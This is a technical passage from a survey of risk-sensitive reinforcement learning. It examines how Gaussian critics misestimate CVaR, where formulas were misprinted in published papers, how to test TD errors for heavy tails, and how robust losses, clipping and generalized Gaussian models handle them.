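where m₁ and m₂ are the means and σ₁ and σ₂ the standard deviations. If the critic outputs 10 and 30 and the target is 14 and 33, the loss is 16 + 9 = 25. Tang and colleagues train one network on the whole loss, while Yang and colleagues train separate networks for the mean and the variance.

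The loss compares only the critic's mean and standard deviation with the true values. For action C, the critic's outputs of 10 and 30 match those values, so the loss is zero, as it would be for action A. A low training loss is therefore no evidence that the tail is right.

The standard-deviation term can also introduce a bias, because the algorithms compute their targets from single stored transitions. Action B costs 100 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. If the critic has the mean of 10 right, the variance target is 100² − 10² = 9,900 one time in ten and 0² − 10² = −100 otherwise. These average to 900, which is the correct variance. But the loss compares standard deviations, so its best fit is the average of the targets' square roots. If the program sets negative targets to zero, that average is about 10, while the true standard deviation is 30.

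Fitting the variance directly with a squared error avoids this bias, because the best fit is then the mean of the targets. The bias is small when each step determines little of the outcome, and large when a single rare event determines it.

### The formula for CVaR

For a standard normal variable, the average of all values above a threshold z is φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)). Here φ is the height of the bell curve and Φ(z) is the probability of a value below z. Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev (2018), in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions*, derive CVaR from this expression, along with formulas for many other distributions. The threshold for the worst fraction α is z = Φ⁻¹(1 − α), which makes the denominator α. Rescaling to any mean and standard deviation gives

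CVaR = mean + [φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)) / α] × standard deviation

The factor in square brackets depends only on α, so at a fixed α a Gaussian critic scores an action by its mean plus a fixed multiple of its standard deviation.

Tang and colleagues' paper prints this multiplier as φ(α)/Φ(α), with α itself in the place of the normal quantile Φ⁻¹(α). The difference is large:

| α | Correct multiplier | As printed in 2019 |
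|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.74 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 0.79 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 0.80 |

The printed expression is the correct multiplier for the level Φ(α) rather than α. Because Φ(α) lies between 50% and 84% for every α, a program that followed the printed formula could never be more cautious than CVaR at 50%. For action A at α = 1%, it would give 34 instead of 90.

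Yang and colleagues' paper has the correct formula. Zhang and Sjölund (2023), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-free Policy via Convex Optimization*, cite both papers but print the incorrect formula. They tested their method on controlling the water level in two tanks, with α at 10% and 50%. The formula as printed gives a multiplier of 0.74 at 10%, which is less cautious than the correct formula at 50%.

The published results do not show which formula the programs used. Both multipliers rise as α falls, so either would make the agent more cautious at smaller α. The multiplier is worth checking first when reimplementing these methods, because a policy trained with the wrong one can still look sensibly risk-averse.

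### The three actions again

Actions A, B and C all have mean 10 and standard deviation 30, so a Gaussian critic gives them the same CVaR at every level. The true values differ:

| α | Gaussian critic, any action | True CVaR of A | True CVaR of B | True CVaR of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63 | 63 | 100 | 60 |
| 1% | 90 | 90 | 100 | 131 |
| 0.1% | 111 | 111 | 100 | 277 |

The values for C come from Norton and colleagues' formula for the Student-t. With 3 degrees of freedom and scale 17.32, it reads

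CVaR = 10 + 17.32 × (3 + t²) / (2α) × τ(t)

where t is the threshold that a standard Student-t variable exceeds with probability α, and τ(t) is the height of its density there. At α = 1%, t is 4.54 and τ(t) is 0.00593, which gives 10 + 17.32 × 7.00 = 131.

For C, the Gaussian critic's estimate is slightly too high at an α of 10% and matches the true value at about 8%. Below that it is too low, and the gap widens as α shrinks because a Gaussian tail falls off much faster than a power law. At 0.1%, the estimate is only 40% of the true value.

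For action B, the Gaussian overstates CVaR at α = 50%, giving 34 when the true value is 20, and understates it at 10% and 1%. At 0.1% it overstates CVaR again, giving 111 although B's cost never exceeds 100. So the Gaussian can understate risk even when the cost is bounded.

The mean and standard deviation leave a lot of room for error. The largest CVaR that any distribution can have, given those two numbers, is

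mean + √((1 − α)/α) × standard deviation

Action B reaches this maximum at α = 10%, where the square root is 3. With the same mean and standard deviation, the maximum is 308 at α = 1% and 958 at α = 0.1%. If almost all the spread comes from rare gains, CVaR can be barely above the mean of 10. At α = 1%, the Gaussian estimate is 90, but the true CVaR could be anywhere from just above 10 to 308.

### Reversed rankings and false passes

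An error in CVaR does harm only if it changes the order of the actions, and the Gaussian critic's error can change it. Suppose an agent at α = 1% chooses between action A and a version of C with every cost reduced by a fifth. The scaled action has mean 8 and standard deviation 24. The Gaussian critic estimates its CVaR at 72 and A's at 90, so the agent takes the scaled action. But its true CVaR is 105, so A was the safer choice.

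A safety limit fails in a similar way. If CVaR at 1% must not exceed 100, C passes because the critic scores it at 90, but its true value is 131. If CVaR at 10% must not exceed 70, B passes with a score of 63 and a true value of 100. The critic can also reject an acceptable action. With a limit of 105 at α = 0.1%, it rules out B, even though B can't exceed that limit.

Rankings can reverse even when all the actions have distributions of the same shape. Suppose two actions have the Student-t shape of C, the first with mean 10 and standard deviation 30, the second with mean 40 and standard deviation 20. At α = 1% the Gaussian scores are 90 and 93, which favour the first action, but the true values are 131 and 121, which favour the second. The Gaussian multiplier is too small for these tails, so it gives spread too little weight relative to the mean.

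Norton and colleagues avoided this second problem in a study of investment portfolios. They fix a threshold cost x instead of α, and calculate what share of outcomes, counted from the worst, has an average cost of x. They call this share the buffered probability of exceedance, and a smaller share is safer. For a fixed x, the same portfolio is the safest under a class of assumed distribution shapes, including the normal and the Student-t.

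If all actions have distributions of the same shape, the safest is the one whose mean lies the most standard deviations below x. For x = 150, the first action's mean is 4.7 standard deviations below the threshold and the second's is 5.5, so the second is safer whatever the common shape is. A Gaussian critic could rank actions this way without any information about the tail. But it would not help in choosing between A, B and C, whose distributions have different shapes.

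### Too much confidence in the variance

So far we have assumed that the critic has the exact standard deviation. In practice, it has to estimate that value, and a designer might add a safety margin for the uncertainty in the estimate. The textbook margin comes from a confidence interval that assumes normal data. Kim and colleagues note that positive excess kurtosis can make such intervals too narrow, even when the variance estimate is not biased downwards.

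For n independent observations with true variance σ² and excess kurtosis κ, the variance of the sample variance is

σ⁴ × (2/(n − 1) + κ/n)

A normal-theory interval leaves out the second term. A variance estimate averages squared distances from the mean, so its precision depends on how much those squares vary, which kurtosis measures. For action B, the rare cost of 100 accounts for 810 of the variance of 900, so the estimate depends mostly on how many of these rare costs the sample contains.

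With 1,000 observations of B, the normal-theory 95% interval for the standard deviation is about 30 ± 1.3, but the correct interval is about 30 ± 2.5. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true value only about 70% of the time. More data narrows both intervals but barely changes the ratio of their widths, so coverage stays near 70% however large the sample is.

For action C, κ is infinite, so the formula gives no finite answer. The sample variance still converges to the true value, but halving its error takes about eight times as much data, instead of the usual four. In most samples it is too low, because they contain too few of the extreme costs, and in an occasional sample it is far too high.

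Kim and colleagues also cite the scaling factor that minimises the mean squared error of the sample variance. This factor is always below 1 and falls as kurtosis rises. For ten observations of B, it is 0.58. Such scaling is reasonable for weighting training errors, which is their purpose, but it would be a mistake in a risk estimate because it lowers the estimated spread most when the tail is heaviest.

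### Worst Cases Policy Gradients on the road

Tang and colleagues built their method on deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG), a standard actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions. They gave α to both the actor and the critic as an extra input and drew a new α at random for each training episode, so one pair of networks learned a range of policies, from very cautious to risk-neutral.

The agent controlled a car's acceleration in a simple driving simulator. It had to turn left across oncoming traffic or merge onto a highway, while other drivers yielded, ignored it or sped up at random. The penalty for a collision was 50. A completed manoeuvre earned more the sooner it ended, and an incomplete one earned nothing. The team had first tried raising the collision penalty, for instance to 1,000, but the policies this produced often did not attempt the manoeuvre.

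They then tested the policies in traffic that was faster or denser than in training, with 100 trials per condition. In the left turn, the policies with α at 30% or below completed every turn without a collision, though 100 trials without a crash are compatible with a true crash rate of up to 3%. The policy with α at 100% crashed in 15% to 26% of trials, and ordinary DDPG in 6% to 20%. The effect also appeared in CARLA, a more realistic simulator, where the left-turn collision rate rose from 0% at α = 20% to 42% at α = 100%.

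The results were worse for the merge. At α = 2% the car almost never crashed, but it completed only 1% to 7% of its merges in the unfamiliar traffic, compared with 100% in the training conditions. DDPG completed 95% to 99% and crashed in 1% to 5%. Waiting carried no penalty and a crash carried a penalty of 50, so the cautious policy mostly waited.

These results show that α controls how cautious the actor is, but not that the critic's CVaR was accurate, and it probably was not. Suppose a successful turn has a cost of −30, a collision has a cost of 50, and the chance of a collision is 2%. The mean cost is −28.4 and the standard deviation is 11.2, so the Gaussian CVaR at α = 2% is −1.3, a small gain. The true CVaR is 50, because every episode in the worst 2% is a collision. Halving the chance of a collision still lowers the Gaussian figure to about −10, so the actor can learn to avoid collisions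 even though the estimate is badly wrong.

The comparison between high and low α is also flawed. At α = 100%, CVaR equals the mean, so that policy should behave like DDPG. But in the training conditions it crashed in 15% of left turns, while DDPG never crashed. Part of the apparent benefit of a low α therefore probably comes from comparing it with a poorly learned policy at α = 100%.

The theory offers little further support. Tang and colleagues prove a policy-gradient theorem for their CVaR objective, but they assume a deterministic policy and environment. When the state and action also determine the reward, the return has no spread, so its CVaR equals its mean.

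### Gaussian WCSAC under a safety limit

WCSAC maximises reward subject to a limit on the CVaR of the cost return. A penalty weight balances the two, rising when the critic's CVaR exceeds the limit and falling otherwise. Yang and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal near a hazardous area. Each step inside the area cost 1, and the limit was 15 per episode.

The baseline used the same algorithm but limited the mean cost. Its policies had an average cost of 14.3 per episode, just inside the limit, but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 141.8. With WCSAC at α = 10%, the mean cost was 1.4 and the worst tenth averaged 14.3. The average return fell from 0.27 to −0.43, so the safer robot's trips were slower or less successful.

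This is a large improvement, and the policy met its limit, though by less than 1. The CVaR of 14.3 was estimated from the worst 30 of 300 test episodes. A tenth of it is 1.43, which equals the mean cost, so practically all of the cost fell in the worst tenth of episodes. Action B has the same pattern, and a Gaussian understates its CVaR at 10%. If the episodes in that worst tenth had all had the same cost, a Gaussian with the correct mean and standard deviation would have put the CVaR at about 9.

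The same group later tested the Gaussian assumption directly in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022), using a toy game in which a spy chooses how much risk to take on each mission. Riskier missions bring more information but leave more traces, which are the cost. In one version, every spy completes 100 missions, so the total cost is a sum of many small independent amounts and is close to Gaussian. In the other, spies who have gathered too little information after five missions retire early, which splits the total cost into two clusters.

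In the near-Gaussian version, the Gaussian critic met the limit at every α but was too cautious at low α. In the two-cluster version, it met the limit only for α between 70% and 100%, and its violations grew as α fell. A version of WCSAC that learned quantiles met the limit throughout.

Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to the Gaussian underestimating the tail. This explanation holds if the high-cost cluster is the smaller one, as in action B. If most spies had stayed and accumulated high costs, a Gaussian with the correct variance would have overestimated the risk at low α, and the failure would have come from how the critic learned the variance.

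The paper also reports failures on two harder robot tasks with a cost limit of 25, where the penalty weight shrank as if the policies were already safe. These failures are weak evidence about tails, because the critics evidently got the mean wrong, and no assumption about the tail could have corrected that. On one task, the Gaussian version at α = 50% had a mean cost of 37.2, and its worst half of episodes averaged only 38.3. The version at α = 100%, which ignores the variance, did no better, with a mean of 40.4.

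Tetteh and Fleming (2026) later found, in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, that Gaussian WCSAC kept the worst tenth of episodes within the limit on two of four simulated locomotion tasks.

### When a Gaussian is good enough

The main reason to use a Gaussian is that its CVaR takes little computation. During training, the actor needs a CVaR for every state and action in every batch, and for many values of α if one network is to cover them all. With the closed form, each CVaR takes one multiplication and one addition. Tang and colleagues judged that estimating CVaR by sampling would take too much computation to be practical at this scale.

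The Gaussian is also statistically well justified when the return is a sum of many small, independent costs. For the sum of ten independent copies of action B, the true CVaR at α = 10% is 285 and the Gaussian gives 266, an error of 7%, compared with 37% for a single copy. The error in the far tail takes more copies to shrink. At α = 1%, the Gaussian gives 353 for ten copies against a true 418, an error of 16%, up from 10% for a single copy. With a hundred copies, the error falls to about 4%. For sums of action C, the far tail remains a power law however many copies there are.

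Tang and colleagues defend their choice of a Gaussian partly by noting that a collision has a fixed penalty, so the losses are bounded. A bound limits the error, since CVaR cannot exceed the largest possible cost and a designer can cap the critic's output at that cost. But losses are also bounded in the left-turn example, where the Gaussian was off from the true figure by about 51. The defence does not apply where costs have no practical bound. In *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) object that a Gaussian misses how fast the tail decays. A distribution designed for extremes fitted the tail of their cost data better.

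A Gaussian critic assumes only that the returns from each state-action pair are Gaussian. Returns pooled over many states, like pooled TD errors, can be heavy-tailed even if the distribution for each pair is Gaussian. A heavy-tailed histogram of all the returns in a training run is therefore not enough to reject a Gaussian critic. A fair test has to compare returns that follow the same action in the same state, or at least in very similar states.

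How well a Gaussian critic estimates the tail depends on when the uncertainty resolves. Once the car is in the busy state of the earlier example, the remaining cost is Gaussian, so the critic is accurate. One step earlier, when the agent still has a choice, the return mixes the calm and busy outcomes, and the Gaussian critic puts the worst tenth at 54 instead of 82.

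## Testing value errors for heavy tails and training a critic on them

A designer who doubts the Gaussian assumption can test it on the TD errors, which every training run produces in large numbers. These tests often show heavy tails. The cause of the tails is harder to identify, because an extreme TD error can come from an extreme cost, a bad value estimate, or pooling states that behave differently.

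### Where extreme TD errors come from

An unusually large cost enters the TD error at full size. *Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2023) gives two examples of costs that can have infinite variance: the running times of algorithms for hard search problems and transmission times in wireless networks. *Exploiting Distributional Temporal Difference Learning to Deal with Tail Risk* (Bossaerts, Huang and Yadav, 2020) puts the kurtosis of daily returns on the S&P 500 share index at 10 or more, compared with 3 for a Gaussian.

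The critic's own updates can also produce heavy tails, even when every cost is moderate. Suppose each update halves the critic's error with probability 0.9 or overshoots and doubles it with probability 0.1, then adds a little Gaussian noise. The error shrinks on average, but a rare run of overshoots can multiply it many times. In the long run, the probability that the error exceeds a large value x falls roughly as x to the power −3.17. The number 3.17, called the tail index, is the positive p that solves 0.9 × (½)ᵖ + 0.1 × 2ᵖ = 1. Moments of a higher order than the tail index are infinite, so this error has a finite variance but an infinite kurtosis.

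*Weak-$L^\alpha$ Noise, Strong Guarantees* (2026) cites a similar finding that stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, can produce heavy-tailed parameters even when the data are light-tailed. In a critic, bootstrapping then passes an extreme estimate on to the targets of earlier states.

Exploration can add large errors, because a random action can lead to a state where the critic has no data and its estimate is far off. Kim and colleagues suspect that exploration amplifies the heavy tails they saw, but they did not isolate its effect. Targets also change during training. When an agent first encounters a disaster, the targets for all the states leading up to it change abruptly, so a log of the whole run mixes periods of small and large errors.

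Some large errors remain however long the critic trains. In *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions*, Patterson, Liao and White (2022) point to state aliasing, where a critic with limited capacity has to give different states nearly the same value. If two such states have true values of 0 and 100, the estimate for at least one of them is off by about 50 or more.

The central limit theorem is a weak reason to expect Gaussian TD errors. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) object that in common benchmarks episodes end, most rewards can be zero, and successive rewards depend on one another. Even if the values of two successive states were both Gaussian, their difference might not be, because both values sum over the same future rewards.

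### Pooled errors and the errors of a single state

Pooling Gaussian errors with different variances can produce a heavy tail. Suppose the TD errors in a log all have mean zero, but 90% have standard deviation 1 and the other 10% have standard deviation 5. The variance of the mixture is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 25 = 3.4, and its fourth moment is 3 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 625) = 190.2. The kurtosis is therefore 190.2/3.4² = 16.45, an excess kurtosis of about 13.5.

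In general, if each state has Gaussian errors with mean zero and its own variance v, then

pooled excess kurtosis = 3 × Var(v) / E[v]²

This measures how unequal the variances are across states. It contains no information about the tail in any one of them.

To remove the effect, the designer can divide each error by the standard deviation for its own state and action before testing. A critic with a variance output can estimate this standard deviation. Without such a critic, the designer can group similar states and compute a standard deviation for each group. But small groups can make Gaussian errors look heavy-tailed. Dividing a Gaussian error by the root mean square of five others produces a Student-t variable with 5 degrees of freedom, whose excess kurtosis is 6. With fifty others, it is only 0.13.

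The definition of TD error that the program logs also matters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (Rojas and Lee, 2026) compares two definitions. The first is the target minus the estimate, and the second is the change that the update makes to the estimate, divided by the step size. The two are equal when the values are stored in a table. In a linear critic that learns from one transition at a time, the second equals the first times the squared length of the state's feature vector, so the second definition makes errors look larger in states with long feature vectors. In tests on an inverted pendulum and the Atari game Breakout, the gap between the two definitions was larger for more nonlinear critics and shrank as learning converged.

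Rojas and Lee average the errors over a batch, which suits their comparison but would hide a heavy tail. Averaging 256 independent errors from the mixture above reduces the excess kurtosis from 13.5 to 0.05. A tail test should instead use the target minus the estimate for each transition, logged before any clipping. The transitions should be sampled uniformly, because prioritised replay picks those with large errors more often.

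### Five tests and how they mislead

The mixture shows the effect of testing pooled errors without rescaling them. A Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom is a useful comparison because its tail actually follows a power law.

A quantile plot shows the sorted errors against the quantiles of a Gaussian. The points lie on a straight line if the errors are Gaussian and bend away from it at the ends if the tails are heavy. The table lists the threshold, in standard deviations, that a given share of errors exceeds.

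| Share of errors above | Gaussian | Mixture | Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.1% | 3.1 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| 0.01% | 3.7 | 8.4 | 12.8 |
| 0.0001% | 4.8 | 11.6 | 59.6 |

A sample of 1,000 errors extends to about the second row, where the mixture still looks heavier-tailed than the Student-t. A few hundred errors are enough to show that neither distribution is Gaussian, but telling the two apart takes tens of thousands. The last few points of the plot also vary widely from sample to sample, so a bend that depends on two or three of them is weak evidence.

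Kurtosis summarizes the plot in one number. For n Gaussian errors, the sample excess kurtosis has a standard deviation of about √(24/n), or 0.15 for 1,000 errors, so a value of 0.5 is good evidence against a Gaussian. Sample kurtosis is misleading in small samples because the plain kurtosis of n values cannot exceed n − 2 + 1/(n − 1). For five values the limit is 3.25, an excess of only 0.25. In large samples a single error can dominate the result, and for the Student-t the sample kurtosis never converges to a finite value, because the true kurtosis is infinite. Kurtosis also does not show whether the large errors are good or bad surprises.

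A mean-excess plot covers only the dangerous side of the error distribution. For each threshold u, it shows the average amount by which errors above u exceed it. As u rises, this average falls for a Gaussian, stays level for an exponential distribution and eventually rises linearly for a power law with a finite mean. For the mixture, it rises from 1.1 at u = 0 to 3.0 at u = 3, then falls to 1.9 at u = 10. Only about 2 errors in 1,000 exceed 10, so a small sample would show the rise but miss the fall. Getting about 20 errors above 10 requires a sample of about 10,000.

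The usual estimate of the tail index takes the k largest errors, divides each by the (k+1)th largest, and divides k by the sum of the logarithms of these ratios. For a true power law, its relative error is about 1/√k, so a relative error of 10% requires k = 100, or 10,000 errors in total if the tail starts at the top 1%. The estimate can mislead because it gives a finite index for almost any data. At the top 1%, it gives about 2.8 for the Student-t, close to the true index of 3, but it also gives about 3.4 for the mixture and 7.7 for a pure Gaussian, neither of which has a power-law tail. The result also depends on where the tail is assumed to start, as in every tail fit.

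Goodness-of-fit tests compare the errors with a complete distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap, over all x, between the share of sample errors below x and the share the distribution predicts. Between the mixture and a Gaussian with the same variance, that gap is 0.11, which a few hundred errors are enough to detect. But it occurs only about 0.7 standard deviations from the mean, and the test is much weaker in the tail. If one error in 200 comes from a disaster and the rest follow a known Gaussian, the gap is at most 0.005. The test's 5% critical value is about 1.36/√n, which falls to 0.005 only when n reaches about 74,000. With very large samples, the test rejects almost any exactly specified distribution, even if the difference is harmless.

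van der Vaart and colleagues applied this test to the TD errors of trained Q-learning agents in 19 benchmark environments. They fitted each distribution to the same errors they were testing, which makes the standard critical values wrong, so they simulated new ones. They concluded that the errors follow neither a normal nor a logistic distribution. *LLQL* (2023) had found that a logistic distribution fits such errors better than a normal or a Gumbel. Both can be right, since the best of three candidates may still fit badly.

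A rejection does not establish a heavy tail either, because skewed errors also fail the test. In *Symmetric Q-learning*, Omura, Osa and colleagues (2024) treat skew as the main problem and add artificial noise to the targets until the errors look Gaussian. The noise has mean zero, so it leaves the expected target unchanged. In simulated robot tasks, their method needed fewer samples to learn than the algorithm it modifies.

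### Squared error as a Gaussian likelihood

Most critics learn by minimising the square of the TD error δ. If every error is Gaussian with mean zero and the same variance σ², the negative log-density of δ is δ²/(2σ²) plus a constant, so minimising the squared error gives the same critic as maximising the likelihood. The same derivation gives losses for other error distributions.

Minimizing the expected squared error gives the mean of any distribution with a finite variance, Gaussian or not. But when the errors aren't Gaussian, the resulting estimate is less precise than one based on the correct distribution. For action C, the average of n costs has a variance of 900/n, while the maximum-likelihood estimate under the correct Student-t shape has a variance of about 450/n in large samples, so it needs about half as much data for the same precision.

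The Gaussian assumption also matters when the agent uses the likelihood to estimate its uncertainty. Van der Vaart and colleagues studied Bayesian deep Q-learning, which learns a probability distribution over critics instead of a single critic. Performance in simplified Atari games improved when they artificially narrowed this distribution, although the exact distribution should work best if the method's assumptions are right. They suspect that both the Gaussian likelihood and the usual assumptions about the network weights are at fault, and better assumptions about the weights did improve performance.

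### Losses that discount large errors

A robust loss limits how strongly an extreme error can move the estimate. The Huber loss is quadratic up to a threshold and linear beyond it. The Student-t loss is the negative logarithm of a Student-t density. A generalized Gaussian loss raises the absolute error to a power β, so β = 2 gives the squared-error loss and β = 1 gives the absolute-error loss.

For each loss, the table shows the pull of an error (the slope of the loss at that error) and the value the loss gives for action B. Action B costs 100 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. The squared error is halved so that an error of 1 has a pull of 1.

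| Loss | Pull of 1 | Pull of 10 | Pull of 100 | Estimate for action B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Generalized Gaussian, β = 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 15 | 1.2 |
| Huber, threshold 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom, scale 1 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.003 |
| Absolute error | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The true mean is 10, but the Huber loss gives an estimate of 0.11. At that estimate, the rare cost's gradient is capped at a magnitude of 1, and the nine zero costs balance it with gradients of magnitude 0.11 each. The threshold would have to be at least 90 to recover the mean. For a symmetric distribution such as C's, all five losses would give the correct estimate because the gradients from the two sides cancel.

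The Huber loss is common in deep reinforcement learning, usually as clipped TD errors. Patterson and colleagues point out that this update does not minimise any known loss, because it ignores the target's dependence on the critic. They propose applying the Huber function to the expected TD error of each state instead of to individual errors. With a table of values, this has the same solution as the squared error, so the estimate for action B would be 10. The loss then only affects how a critic with limited capacity distributes its errors across states.

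Optimising this loss requires the expected TD error, which a single transition does not provide, so the algorithm trains a second function to predict it and clips the prediction. Patterson and colleagues compared the resulting solutions on small problems. In a two-state problem with strong aliasing, the squared loss gave a solution about twenty times worse than the Huber loss did, while on two simple random walks the squared loss was slightly better. They also proved that if the second function has the same form as the value function, the algorithm reaches the same final solution as ordinary TD learning, and clipping only makes the path to it steadier.

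### Separating the reward from the bootstrapped estimate

Bossaerts and colleagues observe that the rewards in a TD error can stay heavy-tailed indefinitely, while the estimates of later values stabilize as the agent learns. Their method stores all past rewards for each state and action, estimates the mean reward separately, and learns the rest of the value by ordinary TD updates.

The estimate of the mean assumes a Student-t distribution with ν degrees of freedom and gives each reward R the weight

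w = (ν + 1)s² / (νs² + (R − m)²)

Here m and s² are the current estimates of the mean and the squared scale. The method recomputes m and s² with these weights and repeats until both stop changing. An extreme reward gets so little weight that it moves the estimate less than a moderate one does.

The test problem had two states and two actions. In each state, one action had an average reward of 2.0 and the other 1.5, and the better action depended on the state. Actions did not affect the next state. Bossaerts and colleagues ran 100 games per method, each with 200 episodes of 100 steps. The first ten episodes were for exploration. They then counted the games in which the agent had the best policy at the end of every remaining episode, and averaged this count over the two states.

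| Method | Gaussian rewards | Student-t rewards, ν = 1.1 | S&P 500 returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD learning | 67% | 1% | 42% |
| Separate rewards, plain average | 100% | 16% | 100% |
| Separate rewards, Student-t estimate | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Rewards that follow a Student-t distribution with 1.1 degrees of freedom have a mean but no finite variance. Halving the typical error of a plain average then takes about 2,000 times as much data, while halving that of the Student-t estimate takes four times as much. On the stock returns, where the fitted ν was 3.29, the plain average was good enough.

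Part of the gain probably comes from the TD learner's fixed step size of 0.1 rather than from heavy tails. That step size makes its estimate about as precise as an average of the last 19 rewards, while the other two methods used the whole history. This would explain why separating the rewards helped even when they were Gaussian. The Student-t estimate also had ideal conditions, because the rewards were symmetric and followed the assumed shape. If the rewards had looked like those of action B, the rare outcome would have had almost no effect on the estimate.

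### Skipping or limiting the largest updates

Cayci and Eryilmaz add one rule to TD learning. The agent skips any update whose size, before multiplication by the step size, exceeds a threshold. The threshold grows over time, so the agent eventually accepts errors of any given size. This lets the estimate converge to the true mean even when the costs are skewed.

The proof covers a linear critic that can represent the true values. The costs may have infinite variance, as long as the average of |c|^(1 + p) is finite for some p between 0 and 1. If the features are linearly independent and the threshold at step t equals t, a bound on the expected squared error falls roughly as T^(−p), where T is the number of steps. Halving the bound takes twice the data when p = 1 and 32 times the data when p = 0.2. In simulations with 256 states and a tail index of 1.2, plain TD learning often had extremely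 large errors, while the modified version converged.

A growing threshold can still delay a warning for a long time. Suppose an agent takes the same action at every step, and the action costs a million once in 10,000 tries and nothing otherwise, for a mean cost of 100. If the threshold at step t is t, the guarantee holds, but the estimate leaves out the rare cost until about step 1,000,000, by which time it has occurred about 100 times.

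A fixed threshold makes the omission permanent. *Bias-Variance Trade-off for Clipped Stochastic First-Order Methods* (2025) describes how raising the clipping threshold lowers the bias but raises the variance. In *Clipped or Unclipped?*, Suvorikova, Gladin and colleagues (2026) proved that a fixed threshold can shift the final answer when the noise is asymmetric. They also proved that, for a simple problem with Gaussian noise, every fixed threshold makes the averaged result noisier in the long run. In their click-prediction experiment, clipping reduced the largest errors with an intermediate amount of data but did worse than no clipping with more data.

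These results concern stochastic gradient descent in general, not TD learning, but they suggest when clipping is worthwhile. *Weak-$L^\alpha$ Noise, Strong Guarantees* notes that unclipped training can fail when the variance is infinite. Suvorikova and colleagues found that when more than two moments are finite and there is enough data, clipping need not improve the leading term of the error bound.

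Kobayashi (2026) limits updates smoothly in *Pseudo-Quantized Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robustness to Noisy Temporal Difference Error*. One version replaces the TD error δ with σ(V + δ) − σ(V), where V is the current value and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, stretched over the expected range of values. The result stays below 1 however large δ becomes. A second version multiplies δ by a factor that shrinks as V approaches the edge of the range. The final algorithm combines the two and adds up several S-curves spaced across the range.

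Kobayashi trained each method 28 times with different random seeds. On two modified robot tasks, the algorithm was more robust than the standard version when he removed the usual stabilising techniques or added noise to the rewards. The added noise was Gaussian, so this is evidence about noisy learning, not about heavy tails. The algorithm sets its range from the critic's highest and lowest recent estimates, so a first disaster would fall outside it, where the updates level off. Kobayashi warns that excluding data in this way could slow learning in large problems.

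### The generalized Gaussian model of TD errors

A model that learns the shape of the errors could in principle avoid choosing a threshold in advance. Kim and colleagues start from the generalized Gaussian distribution, whose density is

f(δ) = β / (2sΓ(1/β)) × exp(−(|δ|/s)^β)

Here s is the scale, Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers, and β is the shape, unrelated to the β of the entropic measure. The excess kurtosis depends only on the shape:

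excess kurtosis = Γ(5/β)Γ(1/β) / Γ(3/β)² − 3

| β | Excess kurtosis | Variance at scale 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22.2 | 120 |
| 1 (Laplace) | 3 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 2 (Gaussian) | 0 | 0.5 |
| towards infinity (uniform) | −1.2 | 0.33 |

All moments are finite for every β, so the family contains no power laws. It can describe errors with moderately heavy tails, but not the errors of action C.

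In Kim and colleagues' method, each critic has an extra output that estimates β for the current state and action. They fix the scale at 1 because learning it as well slowed training. They acknowledge that β must then account for both the size and the shape of the errors. For example, a distribution with scale 1 and a standard deviation of 30 has a β of about 0.41 and an excess kurtosis of about 43. A critic that matched the variance of Gaussian errors with that standard deviation would therefore model them as extremely heavy-tailed.

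The loss that their program actually minimises differs from the model. The exact negative log-likelihood contains |δ| to the power β, but the program uses β times |δ|:

loss = β|δ| − log β + log Γ(1/β)

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this is a different objective, and it has two consequences for risk. First, the average loss depends on the errors only through their mean absolute size. Ignoring the ensemble weights described below, the best β is 2 when the mean absolute error is 0.009, 1 when it is 0.42 and 0.5 when it is 3.7, whatever the shape of the error distribution. The learned β stayed below 2 in their experiments, which Kim and colleagues call consistent with heavy tails but not proof of them. With this loss, Gaussian errors with a mean absolute size above 0.009 would also produce a β below 2.

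Second, for a fixed β the loss is proportional to the absolute error, so the critic learns the median of its targets instead of the mean. For action B that median is 0, so the value estimate omits the rare cost, even though the model was meant to account for rare errors.

The method trains five critics and weights the loss of critic k on each transition by its share of the total β:

weight of critic k = βₖ / (β₁ + … + β₅)

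The weighting rule is meant to rely more on critics with lighter-tailed errors. A theorem on stochastic dominance motivates the rule, but the theorem uses a different scale for each β, so it does not directly apply when the scale is fixed. In an ablation, the rule improved early learning but did not consistently improve final performance, while the reverse rule caused periodic jumps in performance. The weights add up to 1 on every transition, so they can only shift influence between critics. The factor β in the loss reduces the influence of noisy transitions instead.

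A second term in the loss weights transitions by how much the five critics' TD errors differ. It computes their variance v and their bias-corrected excess kurtosis κ, and combines them into an adjusted variance:

adjusted variance = v / (κ/5 + 1.5)

Each transition then gets a weight of 1 / (adjusted variance + ξ). The small number ξ keeps a few transitions from dominating the batch. The formula adapts the scaling factor for sample variances that the previous section applied to action B.

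Five errors are too few to estimate kurtosis. Their excess kurtosis cannot exceed 0.25 before bias correction, and can only range from −3.3 to 5 after it. For five independent Gaussian errors, the corrected value averages 0 with a standard deviation of 2, so most of its variation is noise. The adjustment multiplies the variance by a factor between 0.4 and 1.2, with the smallest factor at the highest kurtosis. If two transitions have the same variance, the one where a single critic disagrees sharply with the other four therefore gets more weight, up to three times as much.

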